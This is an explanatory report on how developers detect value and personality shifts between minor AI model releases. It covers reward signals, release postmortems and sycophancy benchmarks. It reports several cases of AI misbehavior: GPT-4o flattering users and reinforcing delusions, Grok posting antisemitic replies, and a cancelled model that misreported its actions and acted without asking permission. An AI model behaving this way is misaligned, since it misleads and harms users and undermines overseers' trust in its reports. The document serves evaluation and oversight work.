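# Catching shifts in values and personality between minor AI model releases

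## What a minor release changes, and what counts as a shift

AI developers revise the models behind their products many times a year, often without changing the name users see. A revision that keeps the name, or changes only the number after the point, is a minor release rather than a new generation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the first year after launch, all under the same name and aimed at personality and helpfulness. Developers intend such revisions to be modest, but occasionally one changes how a model treats people or what it refuses. For example, OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

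Developers and outside researchers look for changes in a model's dispositions by comparing the old version with the new one on test prompts, recorded conversations or live users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a disposition as a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Before running the comparison, they need to know which parts of the product a release can change and how large a difference they are willing to ignore.

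### The layers of a deployed model

The deepest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text. A developer changes them by training the model further. OpenAI's revisions of its "Instant" chat models mostly change the models' manner. For example, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

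The system prompt is the set of instructions that a product's operator places before every conversation. It is separate from the model's weights, so editing it requires no training and takes effect immediately. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing only the system prompt.

Many products also have a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. In 2025 OpenAI was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In October it retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress and began sending those messages to that model instead. A person in crisis who wrote to ChatGPT before and after the change could get answers from two different models without changing any settings.

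The last layer is the serving software that runs the weights, along with its settings. Some changes to this layer should leave the model's behavior the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing its weights. Other changes clearly affect behavior, as when OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault in September that had degraded how two GPT-6 models understood pictures, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Settings can also change by accident. When OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time options for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, it also shortened a third by mistake and didn't restore it until February.

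Changes in the upper layers can pile up quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three in the company's coding product: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line limiting the length of replies. The company introduced and reversed all three between 4 March and 20 April 2026. A programmer using Claude Opus 4.6 in that product therefore met six changes of behavior in under seven weeks, while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected, so a test run there would not have detected the changes.

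### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a model name tied to fixed weights, while an alias is one that the provider can point at newer weights at any time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI pointed it at a new snapshot five times between 28 May and 24 November 2026.

The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is itself a snapshot. A provider can also change a name from one kind to the other. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so customers who haven't changed their code now get a different model.

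*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls this kind of substitution "product drift" and uses "version drift" for when the provider serves the same model differently. Snapshots protect only against product drift. Of the six providers and hosts whose documents Facchini reviewed, four offer fixed versions, and only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will not change. That promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers (separate models that screen messages) or the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities that the weights produce. Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behavior from a previously stable model name that the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, and outside tests have found that behavior can change while the name stays fixed.

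### Post-training and reward signals

A pre-trained language model has learned to continue text of every kind, but it needs post-training to become a good assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two stages. The developer first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

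A reward signal may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the developer's written rules, or whether users tend to like answers of that sort. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Each *r* is one signal and each *w* is its weight. A disposition such as candor results from which answers score highest under this sum over a very large number of prompts, not from direct programming.

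Changes that each tested well can go wrong together. Suppose the existing reward signals score a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one. A developer tests two new signals, each useful for some other purpose, but each scoring the flattering answer 2 points higher. The candid answer still wins, 3 to 2, if the developer adds only one of them, but the flattering answer wins, 4 to 3, if the developer adds both, and training then pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update, saying that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the main signal that had held flattery in check.

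Testing every combination of changes in advance is rarely practical. Ten candidate changes make 45 pairs and more than a thousand possible sets, and training and testing a model for each set would cost far more than the release is worth. Testing each change separately helps developers choose which to include, but only testing the finished version provides evidence of how it behaves.

A reward can also affect more of a model's behavior than its designers intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. The company had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that style scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than comparable answers without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions rose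 by nearly the same proportion in samples that did not use the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's own answers then became example answers for later training, which strengthened the habit further. The mechanism does not depend on the content of the habit, so a reward that slightly favored deference could spread deference in the same way.

### When a change counts as a shift

Two versions of a model will never behave identically, so the word "shift" needs a threshold. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, supply a definition that fits every layer. Let M₀, M₁, …, M_T be successive versions, each made from the one before by some intervention, which may be new training or merely a new prompt. Let B be a measure that gives each version a number, and let ε be the largest change in B that one is prepared to overlook. A behavioral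 shift occurs at version *t* if

|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε.

The worked example is a model that gives medical advice. B is the percentage of urgent cases in which the model tells the user to call for help at once, and ε is 10 percentage points. Training on medical facts raises B from 85% to 90%, a change of 5 points, which is too small to count as a shift. A new prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning then lowers B to 20%. This 70-point drop is a shift, even though the prompt did not change the model's weights.

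The threshold is a judgment about harm, and 10 points would be far too lax for some behaviors. Whether a measured change is real is a separate question, since models answer differently each time and a small difference may be luck. The formula also compares each release only with the one before it. A model that lost 9 points at each of five releases would be 45 points worse without ever crossing the threshold, so a careful developer also compares each release with a fixed older one.

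Much more hangs on the choice of B. Facchini had language models act as venture investors, reading one startup pitch with founders who differed only in name and university and deciding whether to invest and how much. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the provider DeepSeek replaced the model under test with a successor. (This was a new generation and not a minor release, but the arithmetic is the same.) The advantage of founders from elite universities came out as follows:

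| Measure of the advantage | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money, among founders who got funding | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Extra chance of getting funding | 7 points | 33 points |
| Extra money, counting a rejection as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

Someone who had chosen the first measure would report that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, but on the third measure it more than doubled. The successor had largely stopped giving elite founders larger sums and had started funding them much more often than other founders.

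Averages over many behaviors mislead in a similar way. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, although two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, clearly shifted.

Evaluators can also count changed decisions instead of comparing averages. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, or passing the request to a person, differs between versions. This catches changes that cancel out in an average. If, out of a hundred requests, a new version refuses ten that the old one answered and answers ten that the old one refused, the refusal rate is unchanged but a fifth of the outcomes are different. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure misses changes within an outcome type, such as answers that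 turn from frank to flattering.

### Values, personality and capability

A model's values here are what it favors when two considerations conflict, such as honesty and comfort, or a user's request and a stranger's safety. Its personality is its tone, warmth, and habits of speech. Its capability is what it can do. Values and personality are dispositions, which are harder to test than capability because there is often no answer key.

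A single number may not show which of the three has changed. If a medical model stops telling people to call an ambulance, it may have lost the ability to recognize an emergency, or it may recognize one but favor reassurance. These faults need different fixes, and asking the model separately to label the same cases as urgent or not would help tell them apart.

The three also do not change independently. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring the psychological traits of AI systems, warns that a model may become warmer but more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with and praise the user even when that is less truthful, or may make fewer things up but refuse more often. Anthropic's limit on reply length, seemingly a matter of style, hurt the quality of the model's code when combined with other prompt changes. One evaluation, from a broader set than the company had first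 used, showed a 3% drop.

Developers therefore have to separate the change they wanted from its side effects, which is easiest if they write down beforehand which measures should change and in which direction. In June 2025 OpenAI released a snapshot of its model o4-mini meant to improve the length of responses, but withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected an unintended rise in flagged content.

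Showing that a particular part of a model's training caused a side effect requires a control. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a small model on harmful medical advice and an identical copy, the placebo, on correct advice. On 93 urgent prompts, the first model's rate of recommending immediate help fell by 9 to 29 points (95% interval), while the placebo's showed no significant change. The drop was therefore due to the content of the training rather than to additional training in itself.

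### Where a shift can be caught

A developer can first catch a shift during training, by watching a behavior rise from one checkpoint to the next and inspecting which rewards favor it. The developer can then test the finished candidate before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 with automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers and safety checks. In a partial release, a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. After full release, the developer can still detect a shift through monitoring and complaints, and the remedy is a rollback, which returns all traffic to the previous version.

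A change to a system prompt or a serving setting has no training stage, so it lacks the first of these opportunities. A developer who considers the change trivial may also make less use of the next two. After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to its coding product's system prompt.

Finding a shift late also limits how a developer can fix it. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the reward behind the goblins. It removed the reward for future models, and in its coding product it gave GPT-5.5 a written instruction to reduce the habit.

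## Published accounts of shifts that reached users

When a shift reaches users and causes enough trouble, the developer sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining what went wrong and how the company responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all done so. These postmortems are the most detailed public evidence of how a change in behavior gets past a company's checks, although some conflict with what employees and journalists reported.

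### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April 2025 candidate combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how OpenAI chose it. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The winner became known inside the company as HH.

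OpenAI described its checks in an account on 2 May. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts without any users, covered math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, so they were unlikely to stop a model that flattered well-meaning ones. OpenAI also measured hallucination (making things up) and deception, but more to track progress than to block a release.

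The company then ran an A/B test, giving HH to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked it and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day. But some of the expert testers who talk with each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said HH's behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI's release process had no test that measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not led to a release test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

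Accounts differ on how clearly testers identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the channel was not part of the formal testing. OpenAI needed a better test if it had not recognized the problem, but a rule giving testers' judgment more weight if it had.

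OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". There was a reasonable case for launching, since a few testers' unease is hard to weigh against the measured preferences of many users, and testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens, so this case alone can't show that testers' hunches are reliable.

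The case against launching was stronger, because the A/B test was not an independent check. OpenAI judged the finished model partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the training rewards. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to get good ratings even if its answers are no better for them.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and reached all users on Friday. In its release note, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users began complaining right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

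OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday, 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have destabilized the service. The episode lasted about five days, from when the first user got the update to when the last one lost it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement.

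In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In its 2 May account, it was more cautious and offered its explanation about combined reward signals only as an early assessment. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic. This was an update from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI said had "more balanced responses". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, in a post quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

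An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The default model became less validating only in August, with GPT-5. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not tie these cases to a particular version, so the cases cannot be used to measure the harm done by the April update.

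OpenAI promised several reforms:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
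- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and describe their known limitations.

One decision fits the first of these promises. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Pearl (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had become less lazy.

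### The goblin investigation

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but took months to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. The habit grew over several minor releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI contrasts this habit with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a sharp drop in a test score or a spike in a training metric and can be traced to a specific change.

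After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and the investigation of those words went no further for some months.

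With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, employees and users noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. An average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that personality. If the models had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

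The Nerdy system prompt, which included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", explained part of this. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. It found that the reward for the Nerdy style favored answers with those words. If OpenAI had compared answers to different tasks, the reward might have seemed to favor the words only because they were more common in tasks where scores were high anyway.

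OpenAI then tracked the two words during training and found the parallel rise in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The same proportional rise can be much harder to see where a word is rare. If mentions double from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers in one setting and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 in another, a tester working only in the second setting would need tens of thousands of answers to notice the increase.

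The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the other, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI does not describe a control, which would be a second copy of the model trained in the same way but without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, already in training by then, never launched with the Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy conversations out of the comparison. A search of the example answers used to train it turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

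Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately. OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model's weights. The instruction became public before OpenAI explained the habit. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* traced it to a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. OpenAI published its account on 29 April, along with a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

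The investigation depended on counting a specific word, "goblin". If a reward had instead made the models slightly more deferential over the same five releases, the investigators would have had no equivalent word to search for.

### Changes outside the weights

In July 2025 the behavior of Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, changed drastically without any new training. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplies the bot's instructions and mistakenly added obsolete ones. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

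xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. It blamed three passages in the instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's explanation, these lines led Grok to put fitting in with a thread ahead of its own values, so that it repeated and reinforced whatever hate speech the thread already contained. Two of the three passages are ordinary advice about style, and a reviewer reading them one at a time might well have approved them.

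The company deleted the old instructions, reworked the code and said that it would publish the bot's new system prompt. But its explanation is disputed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's statement does not mention that edit. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which fits poorly with the idea that the bot merely echoed users. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation "easily falsified", according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Settling the dispute would require rerunning the July version of the bot under each set of instructions, which in practice only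 xAI can do.

xAI had already had a similar failure two months earlier. On 14 May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, in a statement added to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It promised new checks so that nobody could change the prompt without review. After the July incident, members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had actually put in place, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the office of Senator Hickenlooper. Even a well-enforced rule of that kind might not have helped, since a review of prompt edits would not necessarily cover a code update that brings in old instructions.

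Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were in the serving software. They affected the quality of Claude's answers and not its values or personality, but they show how a model can get worse for weeks while its name and weights stay the same. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equivalent answers from all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the postmortem:

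- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips corrupted some of the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for periods of several days in late August and early September.
- A compiler bug disturbed the step in which the software narrows the choice of the next word to the most probable candidates. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

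Anthropic's checks did not catch the faults at first, and the company identified them only after numerous reports from users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One reason is that a fault affecting few requests has little effect on the overall failure rate. Suppose a fault spoils a quarter of the answers to the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall failure rate rises by 4 percentage points, which a decent test should detect. If it affects 1%, the rate rises by only 0.25 points, which is easy to mistake for chance. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug began on 5 August and affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests, and its impact increased from 29 August until the fix on 4 September.

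The bugs also overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's own understanding was also incomplete at first. On 9 September its log listed two bugs, both resolved, but the postmortem of 17 September described three.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check a single piece of software against a known right answer. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because checking directly whether the software picks the most probable words takes fewer resources and is more precise than judging whether whole answers have become slightly worse.

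Anthropic published a comparable postmortem in April 2026 about the three changes to its coding product, Claude Code. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

The changes reached users for different reasons. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users disagreed about whether the shorter waits were worth it, and the company reversed the change after 34 days. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it from most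 of the staff who might have noticed. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after introducing it.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the limit on reply length. Anthropic discovered the damage only when it investigated the complaints by removing lines of the system prompt one by one and running a broader set of evaluations. It withdrew the limit after four days. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to roll out more gradually any changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

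### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Case | Cause | Who noticed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes combined | Expert testers before launch, then users | 3 days to the prompt edit, 5 to the end of the rollback |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | New snapshot meant to improve response length | Automated monitoring | Less than a week |
| Grok, July 2025 | Obsolete instructions added by a code update | xAI, which says it saw the replies the next morning | 16 hours to shutdown |
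| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three faults in the serving software | Users | 30 days for the longest-running fault |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Reward for one personality | Users and employees | About four months to find the cause |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A default setting, a bug and a prompt line | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days |

Automated monitoring caught only one case in the table, the o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew after a rise in flagged content. This case was easier to catch this way because OpenAI already had software that flagged problem content and could count the flags, whereas it had no such count for flattery in April 2025.

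The speed of detection seems to have depended mostly on how conspicuous a single bad answer was and how many people saw it. Grok's replies were public, and one was enough to show that something had gone wrong. The new GPT-4o went to every user at once, and its praise was absurd enough for people to share. Claude's serving faults affected a minority of requests, and any one bad answer could have been bad luck. A single mention of a goblin seemed charming rather than faulty. Harm speeds detection only so far as it makes an answer more noticeable, so a model that quietly encouraged a small number of vulnerable people could go undetected longer than one that insulted everybody. The emails Altman received in March 2025 fit that pattern because they came weeks before the update that caused a public outcry.

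User complaints are also an unreliable sign of a shift because people complain about AI models all the time, even when nothing has changed, and often guess the wrong cause. In August 2025, some Claude users correctly noticed that answers had become worse, and suspected that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly replaced them. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand.

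The remedies also varied in speed and in how much they fixed. System-prompt edits, which OpenAI used against both the flattery and the goblins, are quick but leave the habit in the weights. A rollback removes a bad update completely, but it also removes the update's improvements and brings back any faults in the earlier version. Retraining can address the cause, but OpenAI corrected its rewards too late for GPT-5.5. Where the weights were not the cause, as with Grok and Claude, the company could fix the problem fully once it had found the line of code or text responsible.

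### Unnoticed shifts and self-written accounts

Companies write postmortems only about faults they have found and decided to discuss. The table therefore doesn't show how many shifts went unnoticed, and the average detection time for all shifts could be much longer than the times listed. Sudden and annoying changes are likely to be overrepresented because those are the ones people complain about.

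Published accounts are especially likely to omit shifts that users enjoy. The April version of GPT-4o did well with test users and might have stayed in use if it had been a little less extreme. The March version nearly did stay in use. OpenAI said in its release note that this version felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", and published no postmortem about it. The public noticed its sycophancy mainly because the same fault was so obvious in the next update.

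The companies that published these accounts are also the parties at fault, and they hold nearly all of the evidence. Their embarrassing admissions are the easiest to believe. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it had launched despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic had little to gain from saying that its evaluations had missed problems its customers could see. Statements and omissions that limit the blame deserve more caution, such as OpenAI's claim that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, or xAI's silence about the edit it had made days before. Reporting by journalists helps to correct such accounts, but it has weaknesses too. Some of the employees who spoke to the Times did so anonymously, and they were recalling a decision that had already gone badly.

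The accounts also often include few measurements. OpenAI does not report how much more often the April version flattered users than the March version did, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was or what threshold would have caught it.

Postmortems usually don't show that the proposed remedy would have worked. One way to find out is to run the new check on the old fault, as Anthropic did when it gave its code-review tool the changes that had introduced the Claude Code bug. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it on Opus 4.6. OpenAI's account does not describe running a sycophancy test on HH in the same way. Such a test would probably have shown some increase in sycophancy, but it is unknown whether the increase would have been large enough to outweigh good A/B results.

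## Comparing two versions on a fixed set of prompts

A behavioral diff suite is a fixed set of prompts that a developer runs on the old and new versions of a model to compare their scored answers. Such a suite could have included the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. The method is similar to regression testing, which programmers use to check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the developer also has to separate a real shift from chance.

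### Building and running a suite

The developer first chooses which dispositions to test and defines a bad answer for each. Past failures are obvious candidates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed suite of core tasks and previously observed failures that runs automatically whenever the model version or prompt template changes. The suite checks for faults such as weakened refusals rather than for identical text, because an exact-match test would fail almost every time.

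The next step is to write the prompts. Kaplan starts from a "stem", one question meant to reveal one disposition, and rewords it six ways so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. Reasonable reviewers should agree on which answer is the good one. The old version shouldn't give that answer almost always or almost never, so that the score has room to rise or fall.

A sycophancy suite needs some prompts in which the user is right. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer gets the highest score. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes this side effect of training against sycophancy.

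Both versions then answer every prompt, preferably several times, with the same system prompt, tools and settings. These should match the product people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found large differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and the same models reached through the API. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior under test and can even add noise. At temperature zero, a model that would have given an answer 60% of the time may give it every time, so a small change in its leanings can make it give a different answer every time.

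A judge model scores the answers against a written rubric, with the version labels removed. The judge should be a fixed snapshot, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the model being tested. People should label a sample of the same answers to check the judge's scores.

Before comparing the versions, the developer runs a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the old version. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. If null tests raise false alarms much more often than the chosen rate, something is wrong with the setup.

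The main comparison is between the two versions' answers to each prompt. *AgentDevel* (2026), a release procedure for AI agents, separately counts the examples that went from pass to fail and those that went from fail to pass. A list of the changed answers is also useful because someone can read them.

Finally, the developer applies a threshold for blocking the release. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, fixes its thresholds in advance and stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit. In a pilot with four versions of a classifier, it flagged 16 regressions, of which 11 were serious enough to block a release. Classifiers are easier to test than chatbots because their output is a label. Setting the threshold in advance matters at least as much for a chatbot, since a team that has already seen good A/B results can easily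 explain away a bad score.

### Public suites

Developers and outsiders can both compare versions using public prompt suites, so developers don't have to write every prompt themselves. Most of these suites measure sycophancy, but their definitions of it differ.

SycEval gives a model questions with known answers, then challenges its replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which used SycEval that November, counts only "regressive" changes, from a right answer to a wrong one. *PARROT* (2025), another sycophancy benchmark, reports that changes from wrong to right are more common in SycEval's published results. A suite that counted every changed answer would therefore mostly count corrections. SycoBench-600 (2026) measures both sycophancy and how selectively a model accepts corrections.

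*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on personal advice, where there is often no reference answer. It measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings or accepting a doubtful framing of the problem. Some prompts come from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, models still sided with the writer in 42% of cases on average. Other prompts present the same dispute from each party's point of view, to test whether the model sides with whoever is asking.

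Other suites cover further kinds of sycophancy. SYCON Bench, from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), measures sycophancy over several turns of free conversation. *Syco-bench* has four tests of whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's opinions, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and goes along with delusions.

Long emotional conversations need their own suites, because a model may behave well at first and get worse as the conversation goes on:

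- In Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025), another model, by default Kimi-K2, plays a suggestible user for 20 turns. A judge then counts protective behaviors, such as pushback, and risky ones, such as reinforcing delusions. The standard test has 30 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.
- Psychosis-bench, from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), has 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns. It scores whether the model confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or steers the user toward safety.
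- Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, use 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The model writes only the next reply, and the following test returns to the original transcript.

In Spiral-Bench, the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the two versions soon face different conversations and can't be compared prompt by prompt. DelusionEval gives both versions the same history, but can't show where a version's own replies would have led the user. A developer using DelusionEval should run the old version again instead of taking the original transcripts as the baseline. GPT-4o produced most of those transcripts, but Moore and colleagues found that it behaved much better when rerun. They expected this because they had selected conversations that went badly.

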